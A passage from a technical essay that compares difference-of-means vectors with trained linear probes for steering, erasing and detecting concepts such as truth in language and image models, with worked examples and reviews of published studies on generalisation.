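2. Replace each score by the average for its class. Because the loss is convex, the expected loss cannot rise (Jensen's inequality).
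3. Replace both class averages by the overall average. This moves true statements up or leaves them in place, and moves false statements down or leaves them in place, so the loss cannot rise here either.
4. Every statement now has the same score. A constant therefore does at least as well as η, and η was not admissible.

Conversely, the second theorem shows that if β·δ > 0, then some positive multiple of β is admissible with a suitable α. This is because adding a small multiple of β·h to the best constant lowers the loss at a rate proportional to β·δ.

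Together these results single out δ. An edit along δ raises every admissible predictor. For any other direction u, there is a β with β·δ > 0 and β·u < 0, and a small multiple of it is an admissible predictor that the edit would push the wrong way. (The published proof lets the part of β perpendicular to δ grow without limit. When the classes overlap, a predictor like that would eventually do worse than a constant, but the conclusion needs only one admissible predictor with a negative effect.)

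This can happen with the numbers from Haufe and colleagues. The table gives the effect of a step of length one on three possible readouts, where w = (1, 2)/√5 is the classifier direction. The AUROC values assume Gaussian classes.

| Readout | AUROC of the readout | Effect of a step along δ | Effect of a step along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + 2h₂ | 0.9995 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| h₁ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
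| h₁ − h₂ | 0.94 | 1.00 | −0.45 |

The readout h₁ − h₂ is a good classifier by most standards, but a step along w moves its output toward false. A step along δ has an effect of the intended sign in all three rows.

The guarantee does not cover the size of the effect. Any admissible predictor can be averaged with the best constant, giving the predictor a weight t between 0 and 1. By convexity, the mixture still beats the constant, so it is also admissible. Its weights are tβ, so the effect of a step along δ shrinks to zero with t. The theorem therefore gives no positive lower bound on the effect, even though δ is the best direction in the worst case.

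The effect of a step along δ can also be arbitrarily small relative to that of the most effective edit of the same length, so the problem remains even if shrinking β is only a change of units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most effective edit is along β, and a step along δ achieves a fraction of its effect equal to the cosine of the angle between β and δ. That angle can take any value below 90 degrees, and at 89 degrees the fraction is under 2%.

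More knowledge about the readout also weakens the case for δ. If β is known, the best edit of a given length is along β, as Belrose points out. Partial knowledge has a similar effect. In the Gaussian example, a step along w can go the wrong way only if the readout's AUROC is below about 0.97. If the later layers separate true from false statements better than that, steps along δ and w both go the right way, and β approaches w as the readout approaches the best possible classifier. The theorem is a good reason to choose δ when one assumes almost nothing about the model. Assuming so little may be too cautious for a large model that answers simple factual questions nearly perfectly, although the accuracy of its final answers does not measure the accuracy of any one readout at one layer.

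Belrose also measures success by the change in η, which predicts the model's concept from its activations. The argument needs the further assumption that the later layers compute something like η, and the argument from patterns has the same gap.

### Removing a concept

A researcher might want to remove truth from an activation rather than add it, so that no linear classifier can tell true statements from false ones. According to EleutherAI, *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* shows that neutralising the span of δ is necessary and sufficient for this. The resulting method is also called LEACE.

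For a binary concept, Belrose's first two theorems imply that linear erasure succeeds exactly when the class means coincide after the edit. Let δ′ be the difference of means after the edit. If δ′ = 0, no coefficient vector β has a positive inner product with it, so no linear predictor does better than a constant one. If δ′ is not zero, the linear predictor with β = δ′ does better.

Projecting out the classifier's weights does not generally achieve that. The projection removes the component of every activation along w, and the class means then differ by

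δ′ = δ − (w·δ)w

for w of length one. With δ = (3, 0) and w = (1, 2)/√5, this is (2.4, −1.2), which has 89% of the original length. The old classifier gives every statement the same score, but a new one trained on the projected activations has an AUROC of 0.97. In general the remaining share of δ's length is the sine of the angle between δ and w. For the two honesty vectors in Qwen, whose cosine was 0.80, projecting out the logistic-regression direction would leave 60% of the gap between the means.

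Projecting out δ closes the gap, but LEACE does it with a smaller change to the activations. For a binary concept and activations with mean zero, it replaces h with

h − [(Σₕ⁻¹δ)·h / (δᵀΣₕ⁻¹δ)] δ

LEACE uses both directions from the previous section. It subtracts along δ, and Σₕ⁻¹δ, which is parallel to the linear discriminant direction, determines how much. In the example, the average squared length of the change is 2.67 for LEACE and 3.27 for the ordinary projection. EleutherAI derives an even smaller change for cases where every statement's label is known. When the classes are balanced, this version steers with a sign that depends on the label, adding δ/2 to each false activation and subtracting δ/2 from each true one. Its average squared change is 2.25.

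The LEACE result applies to linear classifiers, but the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that in image models, both LEACE and ordinary projection can leave information in the covariance of the activations, where a quadratic classifier recovers it. EleutherAI also tested a version of LEACE that uses labels. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on its output often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

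Erasure is also a stricter goal than changing what one model does, because it must prevent every possible linear classifier from detecting the concept, while the model uses only certain readouts. If a later layer used h₁ + 2h₂, projecting out w would remove everything that layer uses. A newly trained classifier would still reach an AUROC of 0.97, but that would not affect the model's output. If the layer used h₁ instead, 80% of the gap in its average scores would survive. The result therefore explains why removing a probe's weights can fail to remove a concept, which helps when interpreting an ablation that has no effect. It gives no direct reason to add δ rather than w when the aim is to make a model treat a false statement as true.

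### The best shift in activation space

The last argument treats steering as moving negative activations onto positive ones. Im and Li consider pairs of activations (h₊, h₋), for instance from the same question with a desired and an undesired answer, and look for the single vector v that minimises

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

Their Theorem 3.1 states that the minimiser is the mean of the paired differences, δ. Setting the gradient, 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], to zero proves it.

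If every pair differs by the same vector v*, the mean difference recovers the direction and length of v*. Logistic regression may recover neither, because training can turn its weights away from v* and, as Im and Li point out, rescaling the weights by the standard deviation does not necessarily restore the length.

Beyond that special case, expanding the square shows how little the theorem assumes:

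E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² = E‖h₊ − h₋ − δ‖² + ‖δ − v‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on v, so the objective ranks steering vectors only by their distance from δ. The pairing does not matter, since matching positives with negatives at random would give the same δ. Minimising squared distance always gives a mean, whereas minimising the distance itself would give a kind of median, which can point in a different direction when the differences are skewed.

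The objective does not include the model's outputs, which Im and Li measure experimentally. By Theorem 3.1, δ would still be the optimal vector even if every desired answer were marked with the letter "A" and δ therefore partly encoded that letter. The objective also does not measure the effect of adding v to an activation that is already positive.

Still, the formula reflects a plausible idea, that a steered activation should resemble one the model normally produces. Suppose we want to give the average false activation in the example, (−1.5, 0), the same classifier score as the average true one. The smallest shift that does this is (0.6, 1.2), which is parallel to w. It gives (−0.9, 1.2), whose second entry is about three standard deviations from its mean in either class and whose first entry is still on the false side. Adding δ is a shift more than twice as long, but it gives exactly the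 average true activation. The shift along w is closer to an adversarial example, a small change that makes one particular classifier give the wrong answer.

If later layers respond properly only to activations like those seen in training, this is an advantage for δ. Whether they do depends on the model and the strength of the edit, and the least-squares theorem does not settle it.

### What later layers would have to do

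Near a given activation, we can summarise everything after the steered layer by the gradient β of the quantity we want to increase, such as the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". A small step along a unit vector u changes that quantity by approximately u·β times the step's length. For small steps of equal length, δ therefore increases the quantity more than w does exactly when β makes a smaller angle with δ than with w.

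To explain why the better classifier should be the worse direction for steering, all four arguments therefore need the premise that the later layers do not read the concept along the probe's own weights. If β were parallel to w, no other small step of the same length could have a larger effect than a step along w, even though the results about patterns, worst cases, erasure and least squares would all still hold.

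There is some reason to expect the premise to hold, because a probe's weights depend on the within-class covariance of the researcher's dataset, whereas the model's weights do not. If the covariance in the example were +0.30 instead of −0.30, δ would be the same but the classifier direction would change from (1, 2) to (1, −2), and one fixed readout cannot be parallel to both. On the other hand, features in a model can interfere with each other, and training could tilt the model's readouts away from nuisance features that are common in ordinary text. β might then resemble Σ⁻¹δ for a covariance estimated on a broad sample of text, even if it did not resemble the weights of a probe trained on statements about cities.

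The premise is also not sufficient, because β could be far from both directions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes such a case. A hand-picked direction and the difference of means each separated fake from real examples almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. Their cosines with the direction used for intervention were 0.12 and −0.06, respectively, so the difference of means was no closer to that direction than the hand-picked one was. Unrelated directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

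## Nuisance features in calculations and simulations

If we choose the concept direction ourselves, we can calculate exactly how far each estimator misses it. Let the activation of a statement be

x = yθ_t + fθ_f + ε

Here y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, θ_t is the truth direction, f is the value of a nuisance feature and θ_f is that feature's direction. The noise ε has variance 0.1 in every dimension, and true and false statements are equally common. The linear discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ stands in for logistic regression, although the two can differ when f is not Gaussian within each class.

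### A nuisance feature that is independent of the label

Marks and Tegmark draw hypothetical true and false statements as two long, parallel clouds. The clouds are offset from each other along θ_t, but both stretch along θ_f, which is not perpendicular to θ_t.

For example, let θ_t = (1, 0) and θ_f = (0.6, 0.8), and let f be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for both true and false statements. We can think of f as the size of the city. Because its mean is the same for both labels, it cancels in the difference of means, leaving δ = 2θ_t, which points exactly in the truth direction.

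θ_t works less well as a classifier. Projecting an activation on θ_t gives y + 0.6f plus noise, so a false statement about a very large city, with f = 2, scores 0.2 on average and looks true. The scores within each class have a variance of 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46, and the accuracy is 93%.

The within-class covariance is θ_fθ_fᵀ + 0.1I, so the linear discriminant direction is proportional to (0.74, −0.48). It is 33 degrees from θ_t and almost perpendicular to θ_f. Going from y = 0 to y = 1 would raise the score by 0.74, while raising f by 1 would raise it by only 0.06. The accuracy is 99.5%.

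The linear discriminant is also more accurate than δ when the cities in the test data are larger than those in the training data. If f has mean 2 instead of 0 and the threshold stays at zero, the accuracy of δ falls to 69%, because most false statements now score above zero. The linear discriminant's accuracy is still 99%. A new threshold would restore δ's accuracy to 93%, but finding one requires some information about the new data.

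Steering with the classifier direction has a side effect, which we can see by writing the direction in terms of the two features:

(0.74, −0.48) = 1.1θ_t − 0.6θ_f

Adding this vector lowers f by 0.55 for each unit of truth it adds, so the model would treat the statement as truer but also as being about a smaller city. Adding δ changes only the truth component.

This comparison assumes that later layers read city size with weights perpendicular to θ_t. If a layer instead projects the activation onto θ_f, adding one unit of θ_t raises its reading of city size by 0.6, while adding the classifier direction raises it by only 0.05 per unit of truth.

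### A nuisance feature that correlates with the label

Now let θ_t and θ_f be perpendicular unit vectors, and let f represent the close association between a city and a country, which goes with truth in affirmative statements (f = y) and with falsehood in negated ones (f = −y). The test data contain only negated statements, so a direction that relies on f will classify them less accurately.

Suppose first that 80% of the training statements are affirmative. Then f is 1 for 80% of true statements and −1 for the other 20%, so its mean among true statements is 0.6. Its mean among false statements is −0.6. The difference of means is therefore proportional to θ_t + 0.6θ_f, which is 31 degrees from the truth direction.

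The linear discriminant also takes the variances into account. Within each class, the truth component has variance 0.1, which is all noise. The nuisance component has variance 0.74, because f switches between 1 and −1. Dividing each component's mean by its variance gives 10 for truth and 0.81 for the nuisance, a relative weight of 0.08. The resulting direction is 5 degrees from θ_t. On negated statements, δ has an accuracy of 86% and the linear discriminant 99.8%. Steering along the classifier direction would also change the nuisance feature less than steering along δ, the reverse of the example with city size.

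If all the training statements are affirmative, f always equals y, so both estimators give θ_t + θ_f and score at chance on negated statements.

The score is exactly 50% only because the two features are equally strong. Both estimators would get 19% of negated statements right if association were 20% stronger in the activations, and 81% if it were 20% weaker. When association has strength s relative to truth, the cosine between the difference of means for affirmative statements and the one for negated statements is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). This is negative when association is stronger than truth, zero when they are equally strong, and positive when association is weaker.

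Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, statements about cities and their negations separated along opposite directions. In later layers, the two directions became perpendicular and then aligned. They suggest that the model first represents something like close association, and that a more abstract feature, such as truth, becomes more prominent later. Model size also seems to matter. Statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

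In the last case, 95% of the training statements are affirmative, and the truth component has an extra within-class variance of 1. This variance might arise if a model represented truth strongly for famous cities and weakly for obscure ones. The mean of f among true statements is 0.9, so δ gives the nuisance a weight of 0.9 relative to truth. The within-class variances are 1.1 for truth and 0.29 for the nuisance, so the linear discriminant gives the nuisance a relative weight of 3.4. On negated statements, δ classifies 54% correctly, barely better than chance, while the linear discriminant classifies only 5% correctly.

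In the table, the nuisance weight is the coefficient of θ_f when the coefficient of θ_t is 1. The accuracy in the first row is for data like the training data, and in the other rows it is for negated statements only.

| Case | Training data | Nuisance weight, δ | Nuisance weight, Σ⁻¹δ | Accuracy, δ | Accuracy, Σ⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent nuisance, not perpendicular to truth | 0 | −0.55 | 93% | 99.5% |
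| B | 80% affirmative | 0.6 | 0.08 | 86% | 99.8% |
| C | Only affirmative | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 95% affirmative, truth varies more | 0.9 | 3.4 | 54% | 5% |

### The rule behind the four cases

The difference of means takes up each feature in proportion to its mean shift, which is how much the feature's average differs between the classes. If the features are uncorrelated within each class, the linear discriminant divides each shift by the feature's within-class variance. With mean shifts m_t and m_f and variances v_t and v_f, the relative weight of the nuisance feature is

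m_f / m_t for δ, and (m_f / m_t) × (v_t / v_f) for Σ⁻¹δ

The linear discriminant therefore relies on the nuisance less than δ does when the nuisance varies more than the concept within each class, and more than δ does when it varies less, so neither estimator is safer against correlated features in general.

The extra variance of truth caused most of the errors in case D. Without it, the linear discriminant would classify 98% of negated statements correctly even with 95% affirmative training data, and δ would classify 59% correctly. A few negated statements are enough to show that association is an unreliable sign of truth. The linear discriminant uses this information because those statements increase the within-class variance of f, while the difference of means reflects only a slightly smaller mean shift. If half the training statements were negated, the mean shift of f would be zero and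 both estimators would recover θ_t.

In case D, logistic regression would do better than the linear discriminant used in its place. The nuisance feature has two values, so it is far from Gaussian within each class, and the linear discriminant overestimates how much evidence the feature provides. With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression would give the feature a relative weight of about 1.6 and get about 30% of negated statements right, which is still well below chance and well below δ. In case B, the substitution makes almost no difference.

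A penalty moves the linear discriminant towards δ. This raises the nuisance weight from 0.08 towards 0.6 in case B, but lowers it from 3.4 towards 0.9 in case D, so the same change in λ can help on one dataset and hurt on another. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports a related result for penalised linear regression, where reliance on a spurious feature depends on the strength of the penalty, the covariance of that feature, and how much of its variation remains after accounting for the relevant features.

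Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the problem in case D. On new data with the same 95% share of affirmative statements, the linear discriminant is 95% accurate and δ is 94% accurate, while the true direction θ_t is only 83% accurate because it does not use association. Choosing by accuracy would therefore favor the linear discriminant, which does worst on negated statements.

Measuring accuracy on the negated statements separately would help, but 100 held-out statements would contain only about five of them. Delzer and Bender (2026) found the same problem with image classifiers in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, where choosing models and settings became unreliable when the validation data contained very few examples that broke the spurious correlation.

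### Using a nuisance feature without needing it

In case D the nuisance feature improved the classifier's accuracy on the training data. A probe can also use nuisance features when the concept alone is enough to classify every example correctly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for the maximum-margin classifier, the limit of unpenalised logistic regression on separable data.

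The lemma's assumptions favour the probe. The concept and the nuisance features occupy separate entries of the activation, and the concept entries alone separate the classes perfectly. For a "clean" classifier that uses only the concept, the training examples closest to the boundary are called margin points. The lemma states that if the nuisance features also separate these few examples by label, the maximum-margin classifier gives the nuisance features a non-zero weight. In the proof, tilting the clean classifier slightly towards the nuisance features moves every margin point further from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the original margin. The tilted classifier therefore has a wider margin than the clean one.

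Four statements can show the effect. Let the first entry of each vector represent truth and the second a nuisance feature. The true statements are at (1, 1) and (2, −1), and the false ones are at (−1, −1) and (−2, 1). The first entry alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. The maximum-margin direction, (2, 1), widens the margin to 1.34 but gives the nuisance feature half the weight of truth. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so δ has no nuisance component.

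The lemma's condition is weaker than Kumar and colleagues' term for it, "spurious correlation", might suggest. If the concept has one dimension and no two examples are equally close to the boundary, the clean classifier has a single margin point, and any non-zero nuisance value at that point satisfies the condition. Even a feature that is independent of the label will therefore nearly always get some weight in a finite sample. However, the lemma puts no lower limit on this weight, so it does not show that the resulting error is large.

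The paper also reports tests of trained probes that do not impose the lemma's assumptions. These tests used a procedure that fits a probe for a concept, projects out the probe's weight vector and repeats. In one dataset, the main task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". The initial main-task classifier did not use this concept, so removing it should not have changed the classifier's accuracy.

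Instead, its accuracy fell to chance whenever the negation words correlated with contradiction in the data used to fit the probes, but not when the two were uncorrelated. In two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Any long series of projections should do some damage, since enough of them would eventually remove everything. But in a synthetic dataset, where both tasks could reach 100% accuracy from their own features, main-task accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger, as we would expect if the probes were picking up main-task features.

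A more direct test of the probes' reliance on the wrong feature used examples where the usual correlation was reversed. The score compares their accuracy on these examples with that of a probe trained on data in which the main-task label never varied. It is 0 when the two accuracies are equal, and near its maximum of 1 when the ordinary probe gets almost all of the reversed examples wrong. In the synthetic dataset, the score rose close to 1 during the early rounds of projection, at every level of correlation. Some of this reliance may come from the projections themselves, which mix the two kinds of feature.

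These results give reason for caution about trained classifiers, but they do not establish that δ is safer, because Kumar and colleagues did not test the difference of means. In the four-statement example, δ does not include the nuisance feature because the feature's average is the same in both classes. When the main task and the concept correlate across the whole dataset, as in their experiments, the averages of main-task features differ between the classes, so δ includes those features too.

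### Image models with inserted concepts

We cannot choose the concept direction in a real network, but we can insert the concept into images and see how the activations change. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to compare classifier weights (the filter) with the difference of means (the pattern).

They began with simulations in two dimensions. The concept was along the first axis, and each activation also contained round noise of variance σ² and a distractor at an angle that the researchers could vary. If the distractor's direction is (sin τ, cos τ), their derivation shows that a classifier whose first weight is 1 does best with a second weight of

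−sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

This is the linear discriminant direction. With σ² = 0.1 and τ = 45 degrees, the second weight is −0.83 and the classifier points 40 degrees away from the concept. In the simulations, the difference of means δ stayed aligned with the concept direction as the distractor rotated.

A second simulation multiplied the first axis by 1,000. This multiplies the corresponding entry of δ by 1,000 but divides the logistic-regression weight by 1,000, because a smaller weight on a larger number gives the same score. The classifier's vector therefore rotated away from the concept direction. The change of units doesn't affect any predictions, so the classifier's vector counts as wrong only if we want it to be a displacement.

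For their tests on real networks, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and increased the brightness of hand X-rays. They also generated images of cartoon birds whose class depended on a single body part, such as the beak or wings. For each concept, they made pairs of images with and without it and took the difference between the two activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 image network and on all three datasets, δ had a higher average cosine similarity to these differences than the weights of a support vector machine, another linear classifier. The support vector machine separated the images better. Rescaling the features beforehand brought classifier vectors closer to the true direction, but δ was still closer.

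This measure favours δ by construction, because δ will be close to the average true direction whenever the images used to fit it resemble the test pairs. The result confirms that classifier weights poorly estimate the displacement that a concept causes in these networks, but it does not show whether the later layers respond more to one vector than to the other.

Two other experiments do involve the later layers. One measured the fraction of images for which a small step along the concept vector would raise the network's score for a class. A fraction of one half means the concept has no clear influence, and a fraction of zero or one means its influence is as consistent as possible. In the bird images, the class-defining part was the only valid clue, so a good vector should give a fraction far from one half. The difference of means gave the most extreme possible result for all three networks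 (ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0), while classifier vectors did so only for ResNet18.

The other experiment retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept vector, so that it would stop using the inserted artefact as a shortcut. For ResNet18 and the timestamps, accuracy on images that all carried a timestamp rose from 54% to 60% with the logistic-regression vector and to 73% with δ. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with δ, and only to 83% with logistic regression. With the brightened X-rays, accuracy on the altered images was higher with logistic regression (74%) than with δ (67%). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have correlated with the artefact direction in that case.

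They recommend δ for applications that need the concept's direction, and classifier weights for detecting whether the concept is present. Their derivations support this for distractors that are independent of the concept, but don't cover distractors that occur together with it.

### Concepts that occur together

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) examined the correlated case, using the difference of means as their baseline. They computed a vector for each of 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Attributes that often occur together had similar vectors. Adding the "necktie" vector to the internal representation of an image-generating model gave the people in the pictures neckties, but also moustaches and eyeglasses. The rule for δ predicts this, because if moustaches are more common among people wearing neckties, the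 two class means also differ along the moustache direction.

In a controlled version, the researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. A network trained to recognise blond hair learned to use the timestamp. Subtracting the timestamp's δ from the network's activations made it slightly more accurate on pictures with timestamps but much less accurate on clean ones.

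The proportions may explain this. The box is 40 percentage points more common in stamped pictures, so δ includes part of the box direction. If there were equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, 99% of stamped pictures and 38% of unstamped ones would show blond hair. A δ computed from such data would also include a large part of the hair-colour direction, which the network needs for its task.

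Erogullari and colleagues reduced the problem by computing all the concept vectors together, with a penalty for pairs that are not perpendicular. The adjusted necktie vector added neckties with fewer side effects, and the adjusted timestamp vector let the network do well on both kinds of picture. The penalty is sensible if the features are perpendicular, as in cases B to D. In case A, the true directions have a cosine of 0.6, so making the vectors perpendicular would make at least one correct estimate wrong. The researchers monitored the vectors' quality by AUROC, which cannot show whether the vectors match the true directions when the test images contain the same correlations as the training images.

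A comparison on a larger set of concepts suggests that both estimators can absorb much the same background features. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained unpenalised logistic-regression probes for 148 objects, such as cars and horses, on activations from the ResNet50 image network. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images without the object that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe with these false positives as positive examples.

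The object never appeared in the second probe's training data, yet the probe recognised it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe. The mean cosine between the two probes' vectors was 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that appear in similar surroundings, had a cosine of 0.44. Images generated to match the "car" vector contained roads and vegetation, and removing the component shared with the second probe made these much less prominent.

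The researchers conclude that a significant part of the first probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. This inference is a little weaker because the images were selected for scoring highly on the first probe, so a second probe trained on them will resemble the first to some extent even if the first has found the right direction. The roads and vegetation are more direct evidence that the first probe had learned the surroundings.

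Switching to the difference of means did not remove the nuisance features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that its vectors were very similar to those from logistic regression and typically gave indistinguishable visualisations. This is plausible with so few images and so many dimensions, because the classifier has too little data to estimate the within-class covariance that would turn its vector away from δ. In a test with dogs, a step towards the "dog" vector raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, whichever method had produced the vector.

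Changing the training signal had a clearer effect. When the researchers fitted another set of vectors to masks marking the object in each image, those vectors responded less to background such as the water around boats and the roads around cars. The masks provided information that the image labels lacked, much as negated statements do for a probe trained on sentences about cities.

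## Transfer to new datasets

Marks and Tegmark tested how well directions transfer between datasets in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the directions to statements about cities or the sizes of numbers. Their test sets included statements about what Spanish words mean ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'"), city statements joined by "and" or "or", and looser claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

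On average over the new datasets, the difference of means was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7B model and about as accurate in the two larger ones. According to the abstract of the first version, from 2023, mass-mean probing "generalizes better" than other techniques, but according to the 2024 version it only generalises as well as them. Every method also transferred better in larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, regardless of the estimator.

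Adding opposite statements to the training data raised average accuracy for both estimators. In *The Geometry of Truth*, when Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the affirmative ones, most of the gain was on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although most of the test sets have little in common with number comparisons. Opposites did not always help, however. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a later comparison on the forum LessWrong, one of them wrote that in the 13B model, city statements alone transferred better to affirmative Spanish translations than city statements plus their negations did.

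A high score on a single new dataset is weak evidence of a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text unrelated to truth, labeled by whether the last token was the model's most likely choice or its hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth has a 0.95 correlation with the statement's probability. They did worse than chance on some datasets where that correlation is negative.

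### Why the covariance correction may not transfer

Marks and Tegmark used the corrected direction Σ⁻¹δ only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and used δ otherwise. The correction reduces interference from features that vary within the training classes, but a new dataset may vary along different features.

In the city-size example from the previous section, the linear discriminant turned away from the city-size direction, (0.6, 0.8), and reached an accuracy of 99.5%, compared with 93% for δ. If city size is constant in the test data and another feature varies just as much along (0.6, −0.8), the accuracy of δ is still 93%. That of the linear discriminant falls to 80%, because turning away from city size turned it towards the new feature.

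The LessWrong comparison found this pattern on a larger scale. It computed a probe for every combination of eight methods, 18 training datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, and tested each probe on all the datasets, which included film reviews, science exams and the city statements. To allow for differences in difficulty, the post uses recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset.

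The best probe was a difference of means from layer 21, trained on questions about the category of a text. It recovered 92.8% of the attainable accuracy on average. This is only slight evidence for difference of means, because the probe was the best of more than 1,400 and the post reports little variation between most of the methods. The clear exception was the linear discriminant, which did better than the difference of means on data like its training data but significantly worse on other datasets. A researcher who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* replied that they had seen the same thing.

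The linear discriminant transferred poorly, but logistic regression did not. With only 400 training questions in 5,120 dimensions, the two methods can produce very different vectors, so the linear discriminant's poor transfer is not evidence that a trained probe would also transfer poorly.

### When the model gives the wrong answer

In the tests so far, the model usually represents the correct answer and would also output it. A harder case is a model that gives a false answer while still representing the true one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) fine-tunes 96 such models, using eight base models and 12 datasets. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic error when the name is "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

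Their hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The average AUROC was 0.72 for the difference of means, 0.70 for logistic regression and 0.67 for the linear discriminant. The models' outputs scored 0.59 on the same questions, so all three probes recovered knowledge that the outputs did not express.

The difference of means leads overall because of the arithmetic tasks. On addition, subtraction and multiplication it averaged 0.71, compared with 0.63 for logistic regression and 0.57 for the linear discriminant. On the other eight tasks, logistic regression was ahead by about 0.01. It did clearly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.91 to 0.83) and at placing locations in the right hemisphere (0.82 to 0.77). The difference of means may do better on arithmetic because difficulty in those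 tasks depends on the size of the numbers, so the hard questions contain numbers that the easy ones lack. A covariance estimated on small numbers might then fit large ones poorly.

In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so the labels fit both features and neither estimator can separate them, as with the city statements without negations. What the probe tracks in Bob's prompts depends on which feature is stronger at the chosen layer. Mallen and Belrose found that probes in the middle layers mostly continued to track the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

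They therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe reached 95% of its best margin above chance on the training distribution. This rule suits their models but could fail on negation. It would accept layer 4 for the affirmative-fact probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, although those probes got negated facts backwards at that layer, an error that can't be detected from the training data alone.

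*Truth is Universal* traces such reversals to a direction p that changes sign under negation. If t is the general truth direction, the difference of means is proportional to t + p on affirmative statements and to t − p on negated ones. Training on equal numbers of both cancels p in the difference of means, and logistic regression also stops using it, as in the balanced case of the previous section. This explains why opposite statements help both estimators, and help most on other negated statements.

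There are probably better directions than any these probes found. Mallen and Belrose drew ten million random directions, used Alice's easy questions only to set their signs, and found that some scored 0.80 on Alice's hard questions, matching the models' outputs. The best score from ten million draws is partly luck, but the gap between 0.72 and 0.80 is several times the gap between the two estimators.

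### Medical questions in four styles

A new dataset usually changes the topic, the wording and the way people wrote the false answers together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to change one at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model then rewrote every pair as textbook prose, a patient's plain words, a clinical note and internet slang.

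They trained both estimators on the textbook version of 400 questions, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the models, at the last token of the question and at the first token of the answer.

| Style of the test text | Question token, logistic regression | Question token, δ | Answer token, logistic regression | Answer token, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
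| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Slang | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |

Logistic regression does better on text like its training data. The difference of means does better on clinical notes, the style least like prose, and at the question token it did so in all four models. At the answer token, logistic regression has a larger advantage on textbook prose and a larger disadvantage elsewhere. The ranking of the two methods on patient language and slang therefore depends on the token at which the activation is read.

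This crossover does not show up in the averages. On questions that the probes had not seen in any style, logistic regression dropped by 0.095 and the difference of means by 0.075 when the text moved away from textbook prose. But the difference of means started about 0.02 lower, so both ended at about 0.68.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty in logistic regression hurts transfer to clinical notes by giving too much weight to the textbook data. But a stronger penalty turns the weights towards δ, which did better on those notes, so a penalty that was too weak seems more likely to be the cause. They used only one setting (C = 1 in scikit-learn), which with 800 training texts corresponds to λ = 1/800 in the loss in the first section. Testing several other values of C would have shown which explanation is right.

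More variety in training helped less here than it did with negation. A logistic probe trained on a mixture of all four styles gained an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles. But its average over all four styles was 0.729, almost the same as the 0.728 reached by a probe trained on patient language alone. Negation reverses the relation between a nuisance feature and the label, whereas a change of style need not. These probes also had trouble with negation. One gave a score of 0.000 to a correct answer stating that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent".

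Moving to a different exam lowered AUROC more than changing the style did, though Mishra and colleagues tested this only for logistic regression. AUROC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. Rewriting only the MedMCQA questions, not the answers, in the style of MedQA barely changed AUROC (0.559 compared with 0.561). When the language model also rewrote the answers, AUROC rose to 0.727.

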